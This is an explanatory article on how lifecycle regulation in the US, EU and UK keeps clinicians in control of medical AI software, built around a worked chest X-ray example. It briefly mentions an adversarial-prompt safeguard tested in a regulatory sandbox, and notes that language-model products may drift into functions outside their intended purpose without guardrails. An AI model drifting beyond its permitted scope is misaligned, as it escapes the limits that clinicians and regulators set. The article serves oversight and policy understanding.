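# How lifecycle loops keep clinicians in control of medical AI software

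## What are lifecycle loops, and what counts as a clinician being in control?

Medical AI software uses machine learning to help clinicians diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease. Some products mark suspicious areas on scans, and others estimate a patient's risk of getting worse. Newer ones draft clinical notes or carry out tasks with little supervision. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators manage this software through a cycle called the lifecycle loop. The manufacturer states what the software is for, builds it and tests it. A hospital then uses it, experience from that use informs a revised version, and the cycle starts again.

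One purpose of the loop is to keep clinicians in control, meaning that they have the practical ability to understand, check, overrule and stop the software, with the time and authority to do so. Having a doctor sign every AI-assisted decision does not by itself give her that control.

### Device, manufacturer, deployer, clinician

Whether software is a medical device depends on its purpose. In the United Kingdom, AI intended for a medical purpose is a medical device and is subject to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A program that only types up a consultation may therefore fall outside the regulations, but an update that makes it suggest diagnoses may bring it under them.

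The lifecycle loop in its full legal form covers only part of the AI that clinicians use. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), diagnostic AI in radiology is regulated, but risk scores in emergency departments are often local products that no regulator has examined, and family doctors often use unregulated general-purpose generative AI.

Three parties share the work. The manufacturer is legally responsible for placing the device on the market, the deployer is the hospital or other care provider that puts it into use, and the clinician uses its output in caring for a patient. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the duties along these lines. Developers define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organisations buy the software, test it locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents. Clinicians interpret each output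 in light of the patient's condition. The duties are split because a clinician working alone cannot inspect the training data, alter an update or detect a gradual decline in performance. A hospital that writes its own risk score takes on the developer's duties as well as its own.

As an example, a hypothetical tool reads chest X-rays and flags those that may show a collapsed lung. It flags 90% of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 90% of those that don't (its specificity). In this example, 2% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung (the prevalence).

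In 1,000 X-rays, 20 show a collapse. The tool flags 18 of these and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. A radiologist therefore sees 116 flags, of which 18, or about 15.5%, are right. Of the 884 unflagged films, all but 2 are free of the condition. She will correctly learn from experience that most flags are false alarms and that an unflagged film is almost always fine, but this won't help her find the two patients the tool missed.

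### One turn of the loop

The loop begins with the intended use (called the "intended purpose" in European and UK law), which is the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, which patients it is meant for, who should use it and where. For the X-ray tool, it might be "to flag possible collapsed lung on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, for a radiologist to confirm". This wording rules out using the tool on children and acting on a flag that no radiologist has confirmed.

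When building the tool, a team collects X-rays that experts have labelled, trains a model on them and chooses a threshold, the score above which the tool flags an X-ray. A lower threshold catches more collapsed lungs but also produces more false alarms. Clinicians have good reason to want a say in this choice, even though it looks technical, because it determines how much of a radiologist's night goes on false alarms.

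Verification tests whether the software meets its written requirements, for instance that it flags at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a test set. Validation tests whether it meets the needs of its intended users and patients in the intended setting, such as tired staff reading poor films from a portable machine. Software can pass one and do poorly on the other. MHRA describes a case from its trial programme involving TORTUS, a product that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes. One of its safeguards was designed to resist adversarial prompts, which are text crafted to push a language model off its task. In a virtual test environment, the safeguard significantly reduced the amount of material outside the product's scope. It worked as specified, but it had no significant effect under real-world conditions because users were not trying to manipulate the model.

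The hospital is responsible for deployment. It connects the tool to its image archive, trains staff, and decides where the output appears and who may switch the tool off.

The next stage is learning from use. Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's systematic collection and use of safety and performance data after release, and hospitals may also do their own monitoring. Much of this work looks for drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how well the software performs. Drift can occur without any fault in the software. For example, if the emergency department starts to X-ray everyone who has had a fall, prevalence might drop from 2% to 1% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In 1,000 films, the tool would then flag 9 true cases and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right, roughly half the earlier figure.

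The last stage of the loop is revision, in which the manufacturer may retrain the model, move the threshold, narrow the intended use or withdraw the product. Some of these changes need a new regulatory assessment before release. The hospital can also roll back to an earlier version or to working without the AI. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on healthcare AI safety, recommends choosing such responses in advance, so that staff can act on a breach of capacity or a harmful delay without first meeting to decide what to do. The MHRA similarly says manufacturers should design their monitoring from the outset, when they can still list the assumptions about users and data that may fail in practice.

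### Control over a case and control over the software

A clinician can exercise control in two ways. In case review, she checks one output for one patient before it affects care. She may also have the power, usually shared with others, to change, restrict or withdraw the software through the lifecycle loop. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call these "real-time" and "systemic" oversight, and add a third layer of compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

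People follow the same steps at each level: they monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist notices a wrong output, judges it dangerous to the patient, and overrides it by changing the report. Clinical safety officers in the same hospital review trends on a dashboard. A governance committee may then limit the tool to certain patient groups, or a clinical lead may suspend it for the affected uses and report to the vendor. One person can take part at both levels, as when the radiologist corrects the report and also tells the people who oversee the tool about a recurring error.

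A hospital needs both because a reviewer working alone may not notice that the tool has got worse. Suppose a new X-ray machine lowers the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so that it misses twice as many collapsed lungs. A radiologist who reads 1,000 films a month will see about 20 collapsed lungs, and the expected number of misses rises from two to four. But even without the decline, chance would produce four or more misses in about 13% of months, and with it, the tool would still miss two or fewer in about 21% of months. She therefore cannot tell a decline from bad luck, even if she catches every miss herself. Across 100,000 films in a group of hospitals, there are 2,000 collapsed lungs, and expected misses rise from 200 to 400. The standard deviation due to chance is only about 13, so the change would be obvious, though someone must first establish which films really showed a collapse.

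Errors that mainly affect one group of patients are even harder for one person to see. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, argues that any scheme relying on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to patients who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

Surveillance has the opposite weakness, because it works on aggregate data, often over days or weeks, and protects future patients. Each of those 400 misses is a person who came to hospital with a collapsed lung, which can become an emergency within minutes. That person depends on someone at the bedside noticing the miss, because an analyst will count it only later.

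A radiologist's overrides are among the best data for surveillance, which can in turn show her which kinds of film the tool gets wrong. This reliance on overrides makes the system fragile in one respect. MHRA warns that users may examine outputs less closely as they come to trust a product, and concludes that manufacturers should not treat human oversight as a fixed safety control. If users do become less attentive, they will override the tool less often, and on a dashboard that fall looks the same as one caused by better software.

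### Present but not in control

Discussions of clinical oversight mostly use two phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, the output has no effect until a person acts on it. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect automatically while a person supervises and can intervene. Writers do not always distinguish the two. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, a 2022 review, mentions both, along with "human-in-command", as analogous terms for human oversight. Official recommendations favour a human in the loop. BMJ Future Health reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

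We can't tell from either phrase whether the human can change anything. Suppose a hospital lets the X-ray tool order the radiologist's reading list, with flagged films at the top. She reads every film and signs every report, so the hospital describes her as in the loop. At nine in the evening the tool fails to flag a collapsed lung and puts the film at the bottom of the list. She would have reached it before ten if the films had been listed in order of arrival. Instead she opens it at two in the morning, sees the collapse at once and telephones the ward.

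She read the film correctly and had full authority over the report. The harm came from where the software placed the film in the queue, which took effect hours before she saw it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe the general problem that a person may be able to influence some parts of a causal chain but not the parts that matter more morally. Requiring a signature does not solve this problem. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 scoping review, observes that a required signature records that a checkpoint existed but does not by itself demonstrate that the signer had any real power to decide.

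W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the current approach to oversight depends too heavily on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation and use it safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). This is a strong objection to case review but a much weaker one to the second form of control, since a hospital could accept his argument and still want its radiologists to have the power to take the tool off the reading list.

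### The four conditions

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set four conditions for human judgement to protect patients. Clinicians must know the system (epistemic capacity), have enough time to assess its output (cognitive space), have the authority to dispute its recommendations (decisional authority), and be able to intervene in practice (intervention effectiveness). Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the commentary, and Yu (2026) repeats its four terms in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*. The term "cognitive space" suggests more than time, since a doctor with ten free minutes may still be too distracted by ringing telephones to assess the output.

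Hospitals can easily give clinicians the authority to intervene without the ability, or the ability without the authority. A policy may entitle a radiologist to suspend the tool at any hour, but if only a contractor who works office hours can switch it off, she can't use that authority at two in the morning. The reverse happens when a doctor can click "disagree" on every flag but would have to justify each click to a manager. The commentary applies the four conditions from procurement through to decommissioning, which seems right, since hospitals have to arrange an off-switch and protected time before clinicians need them.

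*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of what any overseer needs to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access corresponds to knowledge, and causal power covers most of authority and intervention. Causal power excludes what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which overlaps with cognitive space.

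The requirement of fitting intentions, that the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk, has no counterpart among the four medical conditions. Radiologists care about missed diagnoses, but their intentions also respond to what their employer rewards. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that favour accepting AI outputs quickly over engaging with them critically. A department could meet all four medical conditions on paper and still reward speed by paying radiologists for each image they read.

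How much knowledge or time a reviewer needs depends on the task. Thirty seconds may be enough to confirm a flag on a clear film but far too little to verify a discharge summary that condenses three weeks of notes. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing one named reviewer's capacities with the specific checking she has to do. On this account, a single shortfall is enough to undermine oversight if it stops the reviewer from detecting, correcting or escalating an error. Atiku and colleagues developed the idea from 64 public Reddit threads and did not observe a working AI system, so it offers a way to diagnose the problem but does not measure how common it is.

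### Meaningful human control

The same difficulty arose in the debate about autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" originated. Governments agreed that humans should stay in control but could not say what that meant. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. An image classifier that separated wolves from huskies failed this requirement. It gave good results, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The test for tracking is therefore whether the output would still be right if the circumstances were different. Suppose that the X-ray tool mostly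 detects chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It could reach 90% sensitivity on an archive full of treated patients, but it would miss patients who have not been treated yet, who are the ones it is meant to find.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand its capabilities and possible effects, or be in a position to. The same person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink. If the X-ray tool detects drains and the radiologist had no way of knowing, responsibility may lie with the people who chose the training archive or the hospital that skipped a local test. Users still have a duty to check that the system lets them do what they ought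 to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult.

The four conditions apply to a person in a post, while tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement of software and people, so either test can be met when the other is not. A radiologist who knew about the drains, and had the time and authority to reread every unflagged film, would meet the four conditions even if the tool alone failed to track what matters. The opposite case is more troubling for clinicians, because a manufacturer might satisfy both tracking and tracing while the doctor on the ward has no power to stop anything. This is possible because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons under all circumstances, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or other people along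 the chain.

The four conditions are the more direct test of clinician control. The philosophical account is more useful for finding out who upstream should have supplied what the clinician lacked. It also exposes a disagreement that a checklist can hide, because tracking requires someone to decide whose reasons count, and the definition does not specify who decides. For example, a manufacturer that fears missed diagnoses will want a low threshold on the X-ray tool, while an emergency department with 98 false alarms in every 1,000 films may want a higher one, though both are concerned with patients' safety.

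## Why does device regulation follow the software after approval?

A threshold that the manufacturer and the emergency department agree on for the X-ray tool may no longer suit the patients who arrive a year later. Device regulators used to do most of their work before a product reached the market, checking the evidence against the intended use and deciding whether to approve the product. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are moving towards duties that last as long as anyone uses the software. But much of what their regulators have published about AI is guidance, drafts and plans, which do not bind manufacturers as law does.

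### The argument for a continuing duty

The case for regulating software after release has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests before release cannot reproduce every condition of real use.
2. After release, patients, clinical practice and the software itself change.
3. A finding that the software is safe therefore expires unless someone renews it.

There is decent evidence that controlled testing alone does not adequately represent real-world performance. MHRA reached this conclusion after working with seven products in the second phase of its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator try out the rules together. For example, the TORTUS safeguard made no significant difference outside the virtual environment. Seven products are too few to show how often tests mislead, but any test set is limited because it comes from particular hospitals over a particular period.

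A hip replacement may also fail in ways that no trial lasted long enough to reveal. If AI needs closer attention than other devices after release, the reason must be how it changes. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, makes this case in Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*, where he says of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift" as new data comes in.

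Many AI devices use a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. A locked model doesn't learn from the patients it is used on, but its performance can still drift because of changes in the hospital, such as when an emergency department starts to X-ray everyone who has fallen.

Products that use large language models are less stable. MHRA found that, without active guardrails, the model's behaviour alone may cause these products to start performing functions outside their intended purpose. A manufacturer may also build on a general-purpose model that another company owns and revises. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), MHRA plans guidance on how manufacturers should document such a model's origin, dependencies and risks.

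The finding that supported approval held for certain patients, scanners and users. Those conditions can change, but they don't always, and a locked tool in a hospital with steady patients might be as safe in its sixth year as in its first. Someone therefore has to check whether the conditions still hold.

Under current EU law a device certificate lasts at most five years, while a US clearance has no expiry date. Five years is far too long for a product that changes every month, and may be needlessly short for a locked tool in a hospital that changes little. Monitoring the conditions themselves suits both cases better than a fixed renewal term.

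Someone must also decide how much change matters. MHRA warns against equating statistical significance with clinical importance. With enough films, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5% would be statistically significant, but few radiologists would work differently because of it.

### What continuing duties cost

Companies object that these duties take time and can delay useful updates. Two-thirds of industry respondents to a UK call for evidence said the current framework restricts innovation, according to *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a statement from the technology trade body techUK. But HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of all respondents disagreed that the framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. Respondents chose to take part, so neither figure measures general opinion. Both complaints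 could be correct, since rules that delay good updates can still allow bad ones.

Delaying a software update can harm patients. Suppose the X-ray tool reads 100,000 films a year across a group of hospitals and, at 90% sensitivity, misses 200 collapsed lungs. A new version would raise sensitivity to 95% and halve the misses. If regulatory review delays it by three months, the old version misses 25 collapsed lungs that the new one would have caught.

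But the new version might have a hidden fault that lowers its sensitivity to 80%. Releasing it without review would then add 200 misses over a year. If review always finds the fault, the three-month wait prevents more misses than it causes whenever the chance of a fault is above about 11%.

If monitoring exposed the fault within a month and the hospitals then went back to the previous version, the faulty version would add only about 17 misses. The wait would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a fault were above 60%. Good monitoring therefore supports faster updates. The industry objection is strongest against rules that add monitoring without shortening review times.

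The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, partly accepts the objection. HTN quotes the Commission as saying that AI models need "ongoing upkeep and timely updating", which the current UK framework does not easily allow.

The arithmetic also holds only if the monitoring is done, and someone has to pay for it. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, the shift to lifecycle monitoring is likely to burden providers and adopters, who would have to collect performance data and respond to it. In MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied research to the Commission, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills. If hospitals add monitoring to radiologists' existing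 duties, radiologists will have less time to check the software's outputs, which would weaken the control the rule is meant to protect.

### How the FDA arrived at a lifecycle approach

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to regulate adaptive software, which keeps learning in use. Under the usual rules, a manufacturer must seek a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so adaptive software might need repeated reviews. The FDA suggested that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they expected and how they would control the risks, then monitor performance in real use. This description developed into the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer make agreed updates without a new submission.

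In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and MHRA published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. Under the principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data separate, and run tests that reflect clinical conditions. Manufacturers should also give users clear information and monitor models after deployment.

The principle most relevant to clinician control is that developers should assess how the human and the AI perform together. The X-ray tool's 90% sensitivity does not measure how many collapsed lungs a radiologist will catch when she uses it. But the principles do not specify how many films to test or how large a fall in performance should prompt action.

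The FDA issued a much more detailed 67-page draft guidance in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the agency had by then authorised over a thousand AI-enabled devices. The FDA said the draft, if finalised, would be the first guidance to give comprehensive recommendations for such devices across the whole lifecycle.

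The draft covers the product from design to use. The manufacturer should first describe what the AI does, who will use it and where in their work the output appears. Its risk assessment should cover wrong outputs as well as information that users misunderstand or never see. The FDA wants to know where the data came from, how experts labelled them and how well they represent the intended patients. The manufacturer should also explain how it trained the model and chose any thresholds.

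Testing should show how the device performs overall and in relevant patient groups, and whether the intended users can operate it safely. The draft then covers monitoring after release, including when a manufacturer should describe its monitoring plan in the application. For a clinician, the earlier request about where the output appears may matter as much as the accuracy figures. A careful answer for the X-ray tool would have had to include the fact that it reorders the reading list, and in writing it the manufacturer might have noticed that an unflagged film could wait for hours.

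Al-Faruque also describes a disagreement over the word "validation", which AI developers often use for data curation or for tuning a model during development. The FDA uses it for confirming that the product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use, and asks manufacturers not to use it for training and tuning. If a company reports that it "validated" a model on 5,000 films, a hospital needs to know which meaning the company intended, because films used to tune the model are poor evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

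None of this is binding yet. The official notice, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes the draft as "not final nor is it for implementation at this time". The notice recommends what an application should contain, but presents its recommendations on design and development as ones that companies "may wish to consider" across the lifecycle. The comment period closed in April 2025.

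The draft guidance was still not final in October 2026. On 1 October, the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI in that period. These priorities are goals, so the guidance may take another year or be delayed again. Even the final guidance would only make recommendations, and a manufacturer could satisfy the law in another way.

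### From complaint to corrective action

Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality management rule has required manufacturers to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for how a device company controls its design work, suppliers, records and response to problems. In the EU, companies may use the same standard voluntarily to show that they comply with parts of device law.

Under ISO 13485, a complaint can be any written, electronic or spoken claim that a released device falls short in quality, usability, safety or performance, so a radiologist can make one by phone.

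Suppose a clinician reports that the X-ray tool missed a collapsed lung on a film from a new portable machine. The company records the complaint, decides whether it must notify a regulator, and investigates. It finds that the new machine produces images with unusual contrast. Telling the hospital to stop using the tool on those films would be what the standard calls a correction, which deals with the immediate problem. Corrective action removes the cause, perhaps by retraining the model or making the software reject such images. The company must then verify that the fix does not make the device less safe elsewhere, and later review whether it worked. If other machines might cause the same fault, the company should take preventive action before they do.

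This makes the lifecycle loop an enforceable duty on the manufacturer, and a clinician can start it with a phone call. Its weakness is that someone has to notice the failure and report it. If the tool fails to flag a collapsed lung but the radiologist finds it anyway, she may never report the failure, because she has treated her patient correctly and has 40 more films to read.

ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, argues that traditional enforcement suits tangible failures, while software does harm indirectly, through misleading outputs, over-trust, bias or drift. It concludes that regulators need performance monitoring and real-world analysis. ISO 13485 requires companies to gather and analyse feedback, but it does not specify how many films they should check for missed cases.

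### Two European laws for one product

In the EU, one product may come under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, governs safety and clinical performance and sorts devices into risk classes. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it treats as high-risk.

Under the device regulation, a product's class determines whether a notified body must assess it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. If an AI product is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs this assessment, the AI Act treats it as high-risk. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs the assessment, so the X-ray tool would come under both laws. The manufacturer can combine the documents for both, and one notified body with the right designation can assess them together.

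Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight. Providers, usually the manufacturers in this field, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They may build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
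- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Of the four conditions for clinician control, Article 14 covers knowledge and the ability to intervene well, but it does not mention time. A separate article requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and "support" might include time if read generously.

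The duty to enable people to reverse an output also has limits. The radiologist who opened a film at two in the morning could have moved it up the list immediately, but nobody could undo the five hours her patient had already waited. A manufacturer that took Article 14 seriously would have to consider what the software does before anyone is looking. The article's list of abilities does not state this explicitly, but its general demand for effective oversight arguably requires it.

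Medical devices do not have to meet Article 14 yet. The original deadline for AI in regulated products was August 2027. An amending EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review reports. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices, and the December 2027 date applies to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage.

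The Act's transitional rule also exempts most products already on the market from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old design alone, even where a redesign would help patients, because they could then avoid Article 14.

A revision of device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 might remove the duty. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 places medical devices in a group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The revision would move them to the group that contains cars and aircraft, so the requirements would reach devices only through later rules under device law. If the European Parliament and the member states adopt this change before August 2028, device manufacturers may never have to comply with Article 14 directly. The Medical Device Regulation would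 still require them to reduce the risk of user error, but it does not list what an overseer must be able to do, as Article 14 does.

Companies are also unsure which parts of a device count as AI. In its response to draft EU guidelines on high-risk AI, the industry body MedTech Europe asked whether a device that combines fixed rules with AI counts as AI as a whole or only in part (Arnold & Porter, *Virtual And Digital Health Digest*, 2026). If only the AI component counts, a company could argue that Article 14 covers the model that scores an X-ray but not the fixed rule that uses the score to order the reading list.

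### The United Kingdom's plans

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. The 2002 regulations require manufacturers to meet essential requirements for the device's intended use and to document how they do so. The regulator, MHRA, holds in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* that these general requirements already cover bias and the risk that a model works less well outside the setting where developers trained it. Guidance was to provide the AI-specific detail. A British manufacturer therefore has a binding duty to deal with bias but little binding law on how to do so.

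Classification is the larger difficulty. In Class I, the lowest-risk class, the manufacturer generally declares that its product complies, and no outside body checks the claim. This class includes plasters and, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, the note-writing product TORTUS, which its manufacturer has self-declared as Class I. HTN reports that the National Commission found many AI products in this class, which leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. ABHI adds that enforcement in Class I has been especially hard to see. EU law places more software in higher classes, so a product that needs assessment by a notified body in the EU may need only its manufacturer's declaration in Great Britain.

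The National Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. In the foreword to its report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the two doctors who led it write that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed that human oversight was important. Several of the recommendations would put continuing regulation into practice. AI devices would be monitored continuously in use, the public could search for safety information about particular products, and MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, which HTN reports would include fines.

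The most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would have to show that the model is safe in real use before getting fuller authorisation. HTN adds that the early stage could take place at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

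Having clinicians supervise a new model in early use is sensible because tests cannot reproduce real use, but it depends heavily on the supervisor. A radiologist in this role would need safeguards such as protected time and a working off-switch, most of all at this stage, when the regulator knows least about the product.

The Commission seems aware that frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", in words quoted by HTN. To prevent this, it wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state who is responsible for each risk control.

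The government agreed on 6 October 2026 to take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). This did not change the law. Burges Salmon says draft guidance on PCCPs should follow by December 2026. A consultation on which software counts as a device and how to classify it should follow by spring 2027, along with a detailed implementation plan. Arnold & Porter report that a Health Bill would also provide the power to create a licensing system. MHRA could then assess devices itself instead of relying on approved bodies, the UK counterparts of notified bodies. Later regulations would set out the details.

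These reforms could also narrow the law's scope. Burges Salmon mentions possible exemptions for some software, and techUK welcomes lighter oversight where evidence shows low risk. An exemption may well be right for a program that books appointments, but the effect of exemptions on clinical software will depend on how the government defines low risk.

### Software outside the rules

The table sets out what binds manufacturers in each place in late 2026, what is still to come and which clinical software can escape.

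| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding now | Device law and the quality rule that incorporates ISO 13485 | Medical Device Regulation | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 |
| Draft or future | FDA lifecycle guidance, a priority for fiscal 2027 | Article 14 for medical devices, from 2 August 2028 unless device law changes first | PCCP guidance, new classification rules and a possible licensing system |
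| Clinical software that can escape | Some decision support that lets clinicians check the basis for its advice | Hospital-made tools, from most of the device regulation; purely rule-based software, from the AI Act | Products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review |

General-purpose chatbots can fall outside device law in all three places if the company offering them does not intend them for a medical purpose. A doctor who still asks one about a patient must rely on her own judgement and her hospital's policy, without the safeguards that device law would require from a manufacturer.

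The MHRA's guidance excludes AI scribes from device regulation if they are intended solely for tasks such as transcription and summaries, according to HTN. It recommends that users of these scribes consider what they need to deploy them safely. Eastern Eye reports that around 40% of UK general practitioners use AI scribes, although some of those products may be registered devices. Device law does not require the manufacturer of an excluded scribe to look for errors after release. If a summary leaves out a drug allergy, the main safeguard is a doctor who remembers the conversation and reads the note before signing it.

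techUK reports that the Commission has proposed regulating each function of a multi-function product according to what it does. Device law could then cover an AI scribe when it suggests a diagnosis but not when it drafts the referral letter, even if the doctor reads both on the same screen.

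## How does the stated intended use limit what the software may do?

Whether device law covers a draft letter or a suggested diagnosis depends first on what the manufacturer claims the software is for. In Great Britain, those claims include those in the labelling, instructions and promotional material, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which summarises a February 2026 meeting of companies, clinicians, patient representatives and regulators. A claim on a website therefore counts even if the manual is more cautious.

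The intended use also determines the product's risk class and the evidence the manufacturer needs. It limits what the manufacturer may claim, but it doesn't prevent the software from producing output outside that use. This matters most for products built on large language models, which can write about almost anything.

### A vague statement and a precise one

A useful statement specifies the patients, the users, the setting, the inputs, the output and the output's role in a decision. For the X-ray tool, "to assist clinicians with chest imaging" would be vague. A precise statement might be "to mark frontal chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, taken on fixed machines, of adults in emergency departments; a radiologist reads every film in order of arrival, marked or not".

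| | Vague statement | Precise statement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Anyone | Adults |
| Users | Any clinician | Radiologists |
| Setting | Anywhere | Emergency departments |
| Inputs | Any chest imaging, perhaps including CT | Frontal X-rays from fixed machines |
| Output | "Assistance" | A mark on films that may show a collapsed lung |
| Role in the decision | Unclear | The radiologist reads every film, and the mark does not change the order |

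British law sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" generally belongs in Class IIa or above. The term covers software that gives a diagnosis independently or supplies decisive information for one, as well as software whose maker claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. With the vague statement, the manufacturer could call the X-ray tool a filing aid and declare it Class I, while a regulator could take "assist" to mean help with diagnosis. The precise statement leaves little room for that argument and would put the tool in at least Class IIa.

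In the EU, software that informs diagnosis is in Class IIa, or IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health. Software that detects collapsed lungs would probably be in IIb, because missing one could cause such harm. The FDA generally puts software that marks or prioritises such images in Class II, the middle of its three classes. A precise statement of intended use can therefore place a product in a higher class than a vague one, which gives manufacturers a reason to stay vague.

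A manufacturer needs less evidence to support a precise statement of intended use. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 138 films that show a collapsed lung. If it tests consecutive films and 2% show a collapse, it needs about 6,900 films. The vague statement also covers children, hospital wards, intensive care and portable machines. Two age groups, three settings and two kinds of machine make 12 combinations, and testing each one to the same standard would take about 83,000 films. Manufacturers can reduce these numbers by using archives with a high proportion of collapsed lungs, but they still need cases from every group they claim to serve.

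The wording also changes the clinician's task. Suppose a junior emergency doctor sees that the tool has not marked a film and sends the patient home. This arguably fits the vague statement, but under the precise one it is off-label use, meaning outside the tool's intended use, and nobody has tested whether it is safe. Her experience will encourage her to keep doing it, because patients with unmarked films rarely have a collapse, but the tool still misses a tenth of the patients who have one.

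A narrow statement of intended use also has drawbacks. If it excludes children, they get no benefit from the tool, even if it would work well for them. A manufacturer can also write a narrow statement to protect itself while its sales staff demonstrate the product in children's hospitals. The breadth of British law helps here because sales material is part of the evidence of the manufacturer's intent.

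### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, some software that gives clinical advice is not a device at all. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA interprets it in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January. Software must meet all four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reproduce in part. In plainer words, the developer must intend the software:

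1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information;
3. to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a particular patient.

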